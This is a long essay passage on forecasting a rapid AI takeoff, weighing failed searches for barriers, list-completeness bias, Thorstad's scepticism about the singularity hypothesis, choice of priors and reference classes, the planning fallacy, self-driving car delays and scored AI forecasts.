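How much a failed search lowers the probability of a barrier depends on how easy the barrier would be to find, which people don't know in advance. For example, there might be a 50% chance that a barrier exists, and it might be equally likely to be an easy kind that a search finds 90% of the time or a hard kind that it finds 10% of the time. A search that finds nothing then lowers the probability of a barrier to 33%, but any remaining barrier is 90% likely to be the hard kind. A second search of the same quality would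 therefore have only an 18% chance of finding a barrier if one exists, and finding nothing again would lower the probability only to about 29%. If the hard kind is impossible to find before AI reaches a larger scale, failed searches before then can't lower the probability below 33%, however many people look.

Ten searches that find no obstacle can be almost ten times as reassuring as one if each uses a different method, such as an economic model, a study inside an AI company or a review of how other technologies stalled. They are much less reassuring if ten people think about the same list of possible obstacles in the same way.

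The philosopher Kyle Stanford has given the best-known reason to expect the hard kind. Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the right one. In a 2006 book, Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that their evidence supported equally well and that their successors later accepted. For instance, the evidence that convinced people of Newton's mechanics fitted general relativity just as well, but nobody had imagined general relativity. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

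It is a serious problem for anyone who forecasts a rapid takeoff by ruling out barriers one at a time, but it is less serious for AI than for fundamental physics, for two reasons. First, most obstacles to a technology involve familiar things, such as money, materials and time. Nobody needs a new concept of space to think that experiments may be too slow. Second, people can often name the general kind of obstacle without knowing the details. Someone who wrote "research gets harder" on a list in 2011 had covered thousands of specific difficulties that nobody could have described then. But such a broad entry gives very little indication of the obstacle's size, which determines whether it is a barrier. Broad entries therefore make it much more likely that a barrier is somewhere on the list, but only slightly more likely that anyone will recognise it as one.

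Dawid and colleagues sketch a reply to doubts of this kind. If similar theories from the same research programme have kept making successful predictions, that suggests there weren't many good alternatives to them, and so probably not many to the new theory either. AI has a similar record. People who predicted that the next generation of models would continue the trend have mostly been right, which suggests there were few hidden barriers over that period. But the reply depends on the new case being similar to the old ones, and research that AI does almost entirely by itself is different enough that the record should count for less.

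### The car that wouldn't start

People also tend to think a list they are shown is more complete than it is. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in an experiment published in 1978. They gave college students a chart of reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason would cause. One group of 93 saw six main causes and a seventh category for all other problems. Another group of 29 saw the chart without three of the main causes, and a third group of 26 saw it without the other three.

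The students who saw a shortened chart should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". They moved only a small part, as these average answers show:

| Cause | Full chart | Shortened chart A | Shortened chart B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% |
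| Engine | 8% | 12% | removed |
| Mischief | 5% | removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| What "all other" should have been | 8% | 47% | 61% |

The last row adds up what the first group gave to the missing causes and to "all other problems". Students who saw chart A should have raised "all other problems" by 39 percentage points, but they raised it by 6. They gave most of the missing share to the causes still on the chart. A second study had the same result, and people in it who saw a shortened chart also thought that cars fail to start less often.

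Experience reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. The psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics who saw the full chart gave 6% to "all other problems". The 16 who saw chart A gave it about 22%, when 44% would have been right. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but in their data the mechanics did somewhat better, making about 40% of the necessary adjustment while the students made only about 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, however. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study comparing experts with laymen, also found that people who know more about a subject are less biased but still don't adjust fully.

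Why this happens is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes the chart doesn't show. They may find the categories ambiguous and count a missing cause under one that is still there. Or they may trust whoever made the chart to have included everything important. If trust is the main reason, the students weren't being so foolish, because real charts usually do include the main causes.

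Nobody seems to have run this experiment with obstacles to AI, and the numbers can't simply carry over, because mechanics know from experience why cars don't start, while nobody has a complete list of what could slow down AI. But the instructions told the students that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", and this warning did little good. Authors who call their list of obstacles incomplete, as Sandberg and Genewein et al. both did, may therefore help their readers less than they hope.

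Overestimating how complete a list is can have a large effect on a forecast. If a reader feels that a list leaves out only 14% of what matters, they might put its search power at 86%. Starting from a 50% chance that a barrier exists, they would lower their estimate to 12% after finding none on the list. But if the list leaves out 47%, its search power is about 53%, and they should have stopped at 32%. Readers can guard against this error by writing their own list before reading anyone else's, then checking how many of their entries the published list lacks.

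People overrate their own knowledge in much the same way. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right, they were right only 73% of the time. For general-knowledge questions, the figure was 80%. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. So when an expert says they would almost certainly have noticed a barrier by now, 99% is too high to put into the formula. With 73%, someone who started with a 50% probability that a barrier exists ends up at 21% instead of 1%.

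### Failing to see a way round

The same test applies to claims that a barrier exists. People often support these claims by arguing that nobody can see how AI would get past a particular obstacle. This failure to find a route is stronger evidence of a barrier the more likely the searchers were to find a route if one existed.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 70% chance that a route around an obstacle exists, and that an afternoon's thought would have a 10% chance of finding it if it does. Failing to find it that afternoon lowers the probability that it exists only to 68%. If hundreds of good researchers have tried for years, with an 80% chance of finding it, their failure lowers the probability to 32%. "I can't imagine how they would solve this" is therefore weak evidence of a barrier from almost anyone, while a long record of serious failed attempts is much stronger.

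Even a strong search can mislead if later searchers are better. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved it. The long human failure was good evidence that people couldn't easily find a proof by the methods they knew, but poor evidence about what people and AI could find together. Someone who doubts that AI will get past an obstacle because human researchers haven't is making the same inference. A better searcher might also find a barrier that people have overlooked.

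The search for ways round an obstacle and the search for proof that there are none may not be equally powerful, because companies pay thousands of people to do the first and far fewer to do the second. When an obstacle has resisted serious work for a long time, the failure to get round it supports the sceptics, since the search that failed is often the better-funded one. But it takes only one success, by anyone, at any time during the forecast period, to get past the obstacle.

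How much a better searcher will help also depends on the obstacle. If chips are short, a capable AI can still look for ways to use fewer. But if AI can't come up with new research ideas, or can't tell which of its ideas are good, the same weakness will hinder its search for a solution, and people will have to work out more of the solution themselves.

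## Who bears the burden of proof

If a search for barriers finds none, how confident people should be that none exists depends partly on how likely a barrier seemed beforehand. The philosopher David Thorstad calls the intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and argues that it deserves little credence until its supporters produce strong evidence.

He means an ambitious version, the "singularity hypothesis", which states that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours and humanity's fate depends on it. Exponential growth often isn't fast enough for this. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence becomes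 infinite at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

A takeoff can be rapid without any of this, for example if AI gets far beyond human level in three years and then levels off.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad's first reason is that such growth is very unusual. He says it isn't enough to show that it is physically possible or that the evidence doesn't rule it out. He gives the example of world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

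Second, good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would have the same trouble, because the problem is hard whoever works on it.

His third reason is that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion. But a step that nobody can speed up only limits the pace of the whole process, and the takeoff might still be rapid.

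Fourth, growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

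Whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale, as with Naam's curves. Under the Elo system for rating chess players, a lead of 400 points means expected odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in points but exponentially in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR has since supplied a candidate, the length of the software tasks that AI can finish, although people can reasonably doubt that task length measures intelligence.

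The five reasons also overlap. Sustained explosive growth is rare partly because ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks appear. Suppose someone starts at 5% because explosive growth rarely lasts, then halves the odds for each of the other four reasons. They end up at about 0.3%, but they have counted much of the same evidence twice.

### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then asks whether the best-known arguments for an explosion are strong enough to overcome these doubts. He objects that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person covers only one early moment and confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design a computer.

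Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses a formula. The rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort applied to it, divided by "recalcitrance", which is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. If an AI does the design work itself, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows in proportion to I, which is exponential growth.
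- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows in proportion to I². An AI that starts at 1 and initially gains one unit a year reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and infinity after a year.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel out and growth is linear.

Bostrom supported the second case with history. He supposed that the capacity of AI systems had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so each doubling must have become easier relative to the size of the system. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, because chip progress needed more and more research. He finds that some of Bostrom's other points describe plausible ways for AI to improve, such as training on more data, but offer no reason to think the gains would last. He thinks the rest only restate the hope that some insight will set off an intelligence explosion.

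These criticisms seem right. But refuting an argument for an intelligence explosion, like refuting Chollet's arguments for a barrier, only returns readers to the view they held before hearing it. If Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments both fail, an explosion is unlikely only if it was unlikely to begin with or if the other reasons for doubt make it so.

### A prior and a threshold

In a criminal court, the prosecution has the burden of proof, so the defendant goes free if the evidence is inconclusive. The court needs this rule because it has to reach a verdict, whereas a forecaster can give a probability such as 15% or 40%. In forecasting, a "burden of proof" has to mean either a low prior or a high threshold for acting, and the two are easy to confuse. Courts demand strong proof mainly because convicting an innocent person is so bad, not because defendants are usually innocent.

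The prior matters a great deal. Suppose two people agree that the evidence is 20 times as likely if a rapid takeoff is coming as if it isn't. The one who started at 1% should now put the probability of a rapid takeoff at 17%, and the one who started at 10% should put it at 69%. To reach 50%, the first person needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, while the second needs a ratio of only 9.

People also disagree about the likelihood ratio. If AI writing most of the code at leading companies is 90% likely when a takeoff is coming and 60% likely when it isn't, the ratio is only 1.5, however impressive the achievement. The ratios for several such facts can't simply be multiplied, because the facts tend to occur together.

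A demand for strong evidence is fair only if evidence could meet it. A commenter on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper asked what would convince Thorstad, short of an intelligence explosion itself. Thorstad demands "many excellent reasons" but doesn't specify a prior or a likelihood ratio. Without them, a sceptic can call any new evidence insufficient.

### Karnofsky's search for a fair starting point

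Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had the same first reaction as Thorstad to forecasts of radical change. But in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he tried to say exactly what makes such forecasts seem "too wild" and decided that the reaction didn't justify a very heavy burden of proof. He was writing about when AI will be able to automate science, not how fast it will improve afterwards, but his method applies to both.

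He suggested that people usually react this way because some simple way of looking at a claim makes it seem very unlikely. A founder who expects to build the next Google, for example, has to explain what makes this startup different from the huge number that failed. For AI, one such view is that this century is unlikely to be the most important in history, because there are so many. If humanity's past and future together contain 100,000 centuries, the prior that this one is the most important is 1 in 100,000.

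Karnofsky replied that this century is already unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people have been building computers for less than a century. He thought such facts raised the prior to about 1 in 1,000 before looking at AI. His own estimate was still roughly 100 times higher, so he had a lot left to prove.

Karnofsky got a much higher figure from a report that relied almost entirely on how long people had worked on AI and how much effort they had put in. The simplest method of this kind is the coin-flip rule that Yudkowsky used against Chollet. After 65 years without success, the rule gives about a 19% chance of success in the next 15 years, compared with 0.3% after 5,000 years without success. The report adapted this method and estimated an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Karnofsky's own estimate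 was a little over 10%, so on this view he bore little burden of proof.

The same reasoning weakens one objection to a rapid takeoff, that self-improving AI hasn't caused one yet. Anthropic estimates that its model led less than 1% of the company's AI research as recently as February 2026. A few months without a takeoff are very little evidence about what will happen when AI does nearly all of that research.

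### Whether growth has always accelerated

Thorstad's prior is low because accelerating growth seems so unusual. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI disputed this in the discussion under Harris's summary, arguing that accelerating growth "has been the norm for most of human history". Thorstad called that "deeply misleading". In his view, the economy has moved from slower to faster kinds of growth, but growth did not accelerate within any of them.

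*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) supports Sevilla's claim. It fits a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, which rise from $1.6 billion a year (4 million people producing $400 each) to about $74 trillion in 2019. In the best fit, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9, and infinitely many would fit into 63 years. The curve therefore reaches infinity in finite time, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way.

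Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. The equations leave out the time new ideas take to spread, for example. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed.

The fit is less robust than it looks on a graph. Roodman tested it by fitting the curve to the data up to a given date and then simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and growth was also unexpectedly fast up to 1870 and 1913. This suggests the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the curve predicts.

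The early data are also very poor. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traced the sources of the population figures in a classic paper on accelerating growth. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. He concluded that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

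A commenter who defended the acceleration view accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. But he argued that a model with a few separate periods of steady growth fits the period after 1500 badly, even though it has more adjustable numbers, which make it easier to fit to any data. Roodman conceded to Garfinkel that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that with data this bad, advanced statistics may be no more useful than informal argument. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration.

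Fast growth isn't extraordinary even if past growth sped up in sudden jumps. Robin Hanson, who sees history this way, extrapolated from the few past jumps to a future economy that doubles every few days or weeks. That is a lot to infer from so few cases. But on both accounts, growth today is far faster than it was for most of history, so a prior that treats today's rate as a natural maximum is hard to defend.

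History is much weaker support for a takeoff within months. Roodman's curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take growth of about 11% a year from 2019. That would be astonishing for the world economy but much slower than an intelligence explosion. The curve also describes economic output, which might not rise until some time after AI became far more capable.

Growth can also be faster than exponential yet stay finite at every date, as Toby Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A quantity growing this way might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, over equal periods. Someone can expect this kind of growth without accepting the infinite curve that Thorstad finds so implausible.

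### Which past cases to count

A forecaster's prior for an intelligence explosion depends on which kind of past event they compare it with. The table applies the coin-flip rule to four reference classes, then updates each prior on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. The counts are very rough.

| Reference class | Record | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | About 100 major inventions, none of which explosively improved itself | 1% | 17% |
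| Research fields | Nobody has a proper count; suppose 30 fields, none of which accelerated for long | 3% | 39% |
| Growth transitions | Two, farming and industry, in about 120 centuries | 2.5% per century | 34% |
| Past AI booms | Two, neither of which led to an explosion | 25% | 87% |

The class of past AI booms, which sceptics often cite, gives the highest number because two failures are too few to show much. It may contain even fewer relevant cases. According to a review that Karnofsky cites, excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, while the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

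New technologies are a much larger class, but electricity and aeroplanes couldn't do research on how to improve themselves. Research fields are a better match for the work AI would have to do, and they best support Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find, but no field has been able to copy its best researchers. Growth transitions are the closest match for what happens when people find a new way to produce ideas, although they took generations or longer.

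No reference class is clearly right, so it makes sense to average their priors. Giving equal weight to priors of 1% and 10% yields a starting probability of 5.5%, which evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 then raises to 54%.

Expert opinion is another possible prior. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the median AI researcher in one survey gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI reaching a high level. But those researchers had already seen much of the evidence, so starting from their 20% and updating on that evidence would count it twice.

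### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Some people respond to this disagreement by saying that nobody can forecast such things. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that no one foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and that no one could foresee those of AI. He considered human extinction a "distant possibility", like every other specific future, and thought society should go ahead with AI.

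The blogger Scott Alexander answered him in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that uncertainty would not be a good reason to think we were safe.

Alexander tried several ways to make Cowen's argument work. One was to take a low base rate from past inventions, since none of them killed everyone. But one could instead count the times a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which would give a rate near 100%. He calls trading convenient comparisons like these "reference class tennis". Another was to treat extinction as only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so give it a 1% chance. But anyone can lengthen a list of harmless outcomes by adding details, and that doesn't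 make the harmful one less likely.

Cowen's position is more reasonable as a claim about how to act than as one about probability. He could hold that societies have mostly done well by letting new technologies go ahead, and that detailed predictions of disaster are a poor reason to stop them. That would justify a high threshold for stopping a technology, but applying it still requires some estimate of how likely the disaster is.

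Alexander recommends assigning a 50% chance to a statement one knows nothing about, but this rule also has a problem. A takeoff could take less than a year, between one and five years, or longer than five, and these can't all have a 50% chance. The probability one assigns depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is what he criticised in Cowen's argument.

People who expect a takeoff sometimes make the opposite mistake and infer that it will be fast just because nobody knows of a barrier. Loosemore and Goertzel came close to doing this in 2011, but more recent writers, such as Genewein and colleagues, mostly avoid it.

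A subtler version of the argument uses expected values. Roodman notes that his growth model gives an infinite expected value for future output, so giving it even a tiny weight in a forecast of stagnation makes the forecast's expected value infinite too. The mathematics is correct, but the result doesn't show how likely an explosion is, because a forecaster who gave the model one chance in a billion would get the same infinite expected value.

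### What to believe and what to prepare for

A person can think a rapid takeoff is unlikely and still want to prepare for one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if a rapid takeoff happened. It is worth buying if the chance of a rapid takeoff is above 2%, so someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% should both want it. If another precaution costs $20 billion and prevents the same damage, the threshold is 40%, and only the second person should want it.

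The more harm a response to self-improving AI could do, the stronger the case it needs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists careful monitoring, keeping humans in control, monthly limits on capability gains, pauses at set capability levels and bans on some approaches. Monitoring would probably be worthwhile even if an explosion were fairly unlikely, while a ban that delayed useful medicines would need a much stronger case. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the odds of an explosion, but both want a serious plan.

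A less extreme claim than the one Thorstad attacks may also be enough to justify preparation. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and has much better arguments behind it. The abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly describes the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but safety-relevant changes within a short time as credible.

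Thorstad draws the opposite practical lesson from his doubts. If powerful AI is far off, safety methods designed for today's systems may not work on later ones, and future generations will be richer and better informed. This is a good reason to delay precautions that depend on technical details nobody knows yet, but a weaker reason to delay ones that take a long time to set up. If a monitoring agency takes three years to build and a takeoff takes one, a government that starts building when the takeoff begins won't have the agency until two years after the takeoff ends.

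## Whether surprises mostly delay progress

A forecaster who expects something unforeseen still has to decide whether it will delay progress or speed it up. Many people turn to Hofstadter's law, the claim that everything takes longer than you expect, even after you allow for the law. Douglas Hofstadter stated it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in a passage about computer chess. People had once expected a program to become world champion within ten years, and ten years later the goal still seemed more than ten years away.

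The law came up in the 2023 dialogue that Habryka moderated, because Cotra thought Kokotajlo's four-year median left little room for it. Kokotajlo said he would allow for the law by adding about three years to a forecast, while Erdil would multiply the forecast, as he would for anything else. The two methods differ little for short forecasts but more for long ones. If multiplying means doubling, a 3-year forecast becomes 6 years either way, but a 15-year forecast becomes 18 years by Kokotajlo's method and 30 by Erdil's.

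Kokotajlo's reason was that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take when they forecast by imagining its steps. He didn't think it applied to extrapolated trends. Someone extending the historical growth in computing power doesn't halve the slope to allow for surprises. Kokotajlo did double his shortest forecasts, which he thought relied most on imagined steps. He could easily picture human-level AI in two years, by 2025, so he doubled that to four and put his median at 2027. He found it very implausible that he should add fifteen years.

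The distinction is useful, but most AI forecasts mix the two kinds. A trend can show when companies will be able to afford a given amount of computing power. Someone still has to judge whether that amount is enough to automate research, often by imagining how researchers would use it.

Kokotajlo later conceded part of the point. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* objected, among other things, that the forecast should allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable criticism and wrote that, to the extent that he and his colleagues had formed their timelines by something like planning,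 they probably had a bias to correct.

### The evidence on planning

The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the best-known experiments in 1994. In one, they asked 37 students finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average, and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could. They took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times their prediction. Only about 30% finished by their predicted date.

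Other experiments in the same paper suggest why. When students thought aloud while predicting, they mostly described how they would do the work and rarely mentioned how earlier projects had gone. The optimism disappeared when the psychologists had students connect their past experience to the current task. When people predicted how long someone else would take, they tended to be too pessimistic.

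Large projects also overrun. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was 157% for the Olympic Games, 120% for nuclear power and 73% for information technology, but only 13% for wind power and 1% for solar. Flyvbjerg and Gardner think solar does so well because builders install the same small unit again and again and learn as they go. Some projects overrun by far more than the average. About 18% of the information technology projects exceeded their budgets by more than half, and those projects overran by 447% on average.

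These findings apply only partly to a whole field. A thesis has one author, whereas several companies are trying to build human-level AI, and the first to succeed sets the date. If ten teams work independently and each has the students' 30% chance of meeting its deadline, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. But if a milestone needs ten separate parts, each with a 90% chance of being ready, there is only a 35% chance that all of them will be. AI development resembles both cases, because the companies compete but all depend on a few chip manufacturers.

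Forecasters' motives also differ. The promoters of a bridge or a stadium may submit a low estimate to get it approved, and an AI company that is raising money has a similar reason to promise early results. Independent forecasters have less reason to do so. They are also more like the people in the 1994 paper who predicted somebody else's work and overestimated how long it would take.

### Unforeseen help

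Kokotajlo distinguishes unknown factors from the planning fallacy. He thinks unknown factors should widen a forecast in both directions, because they may speed up progress as well as slow it down. Many people account only for the obstacles, which he considers a huge mistake. Someone with experience in civil engineering and consumer products told him that surprises in those fields had mostly caused delays, but that surprises in computer chips and solar panels had been fairly balanced or had even tended to help. Kokotajlo replied that engineering projects and product launches are exactly where people make plans, so the delays reflect how people forecast rather than how the world works.

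That answer seems too quick. Whether people are surprised by delays or by fast progress may also depend on the field itself, as nuclear power's delays and solar power's rapid progress suggest.

Some surprises have certainly sped up AI progress. When people took a survey in late 2024 to forecast the next year's progress, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 2%. OpenAI's o3 model then raised it to 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The same model raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real programming problems, from 55% to about 72%. Anyone who had allowed only for unknown obstacles would not have anticipated these gains.

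Nuño Sempere thinks unknown factors mostly delay human-level AI. A pandemic, a nuclear war or many other events could disrupt the supply chains it depends on, and it is harder to think of a sudden event that would double the supply of advanced chips. He adds that some surprises speed progress up, and that unknown factors should move a forecaster's probability back towards 50%, by more the closer it is to certainty. Someone who gives human-level AI a 90% chance by some date should therefore lower that number, and by the same reasoning someone who gives it 5% should raise it.

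### Spreading a forecast out or moving it later

Widening a forecast and shifting it have quite different effects. Forecasters often use a lognormal distribution for how long something will take, because it treats halving and doubling the time as equally likely. With a median of four years and a spread of 0.5, there is about a two-thirds chance that the time will be between 2.4 and 6.6 years. Raising the spread to 1.0 stretches that range to between 1.5 and 10.9 years. The table shows what happens at the extremes:

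| Forecast | Arrival within 2 years | Arrival after more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median 4 years, spread 0.5 | 8% | 3% |
| Median 4 years, spread 1.0 | 24% | 18% |
| Median 8 years, spread 0.5 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Median 8 years, spread 1.0 | 8% | 41% |

Someone who has only become less sure should move from the first row to the second, which triples the chance of a very early arrival. Someone who thinks surprises cause delays should move to the third row, where an early arrival has almost no chance. Someone who is less sure and also expects delays should move to the fourth row, which has the same 8% chance of an early arrival as the first row but a far greater chance of a late one.

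Widening also raises the average time from 4.5 to 6.6 years, even though the median stays at four, because a speedup can save at most the time that remains, while a delay has no upper limit. This may be why people who are only expressing uncertainty sound like they are predicting a delay.

Cotra said in the 2023 dialogue that when the question is whether something will take four years or longer, doubt on any point pushes towards longer, with little room to push the other way. Her doubts included whether AI would learn new things quickly enough and whether it would cope with strange inputs. Each concerned whether a needed ability would be ready in time, so it could hardly bring the date forward.

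General uncertainty works differently, because its effect depends on the forecaster's median. For someone with a three-year median, raising the spread from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers the chance of arrival within four years from 72% to 61%. For someone with a thirteen-year median, as Cotra had, the same change raises that chance from 1% to 12%. When asked whether her point also applied to twenty-year forecasts, Cotra said it wasn't a crazy thing to believe, but there were many more examples of big changes to society taking twenty years than four.

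### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best example in AI of a delay that many people failed to foresee. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In December 2015 Elon Musk expected Teslas to be fully autonomous in about two years. The following summer Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride-hailing services by 2021. Soon afterwards Lyft's president predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

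Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more cautious bet on self-driving cars and still lost. *Self driving car bets* (2023) recounts that in early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets because everyone he talked to disagreed with him. The first service that might have met his standard opened in Phoenix in 2022, and by the deadline ten cities still seemed at least a couple of years away.

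Some of the people who bet against Christiano worked in the self-driving car industry and were very sceptical, though he had thought the sceptics overconfident. So the delay didn't surprise everyone who knew the field, even though companies were announcing many early dates at the time.

Much of the delay came from rare events. A car that handles an ordinary street well also has to deal with a police officer waving it through a red light, or a mattress lying on a motorway. There are too many such situations for engineers to list, and each is too rare to turn up often in testing. Cotra thought that five or ten years earlier, vision systems had seemed good enough for everything except these cases, but that they then had to get considerably bigger and the cars themselves needed a lot more tinkering.

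Proving that a car is safe is also slow. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−1.09n/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any change to the software would make the earlier miles less informative.

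Accidents then delayed the industry and cost it money. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company suspended testing. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work about a year later. Ford had already given up on its own self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

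Driverless taxis did arrive, though. By early 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and planned to open in many more that year. If four of those opened on schedule, Waymo would reach ten areas about three years after Christiano's deadline. The wait would then have been roughly 40% longer than the seven and a half years he forecast, a much smaller error than Musk's.

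The programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack have a $10,000 bet on whether fully autonomous cars will be on sale or for hire in major cities by 1 January 2030 (codinghorror, *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*). The cars must do all the driving in all conditions, except in natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo's cars don't settle the bet, because they stay within areas that the company has prepared for them.

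The case of self-driving cars is a strong warning about AI that must be extremely reliable before anyone can use it, but a weaker guide to AI research, where most failures do far less harm. Unlike a self-driving car, a research agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five can be useful if somebody can tell which attempt worked.

### How scored forecasts have erred

One well-known delay can't show whether surprises usually slow AI progress or speed it up, so it helps to look at forecasts that have since been scored. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Their forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

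They expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
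| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

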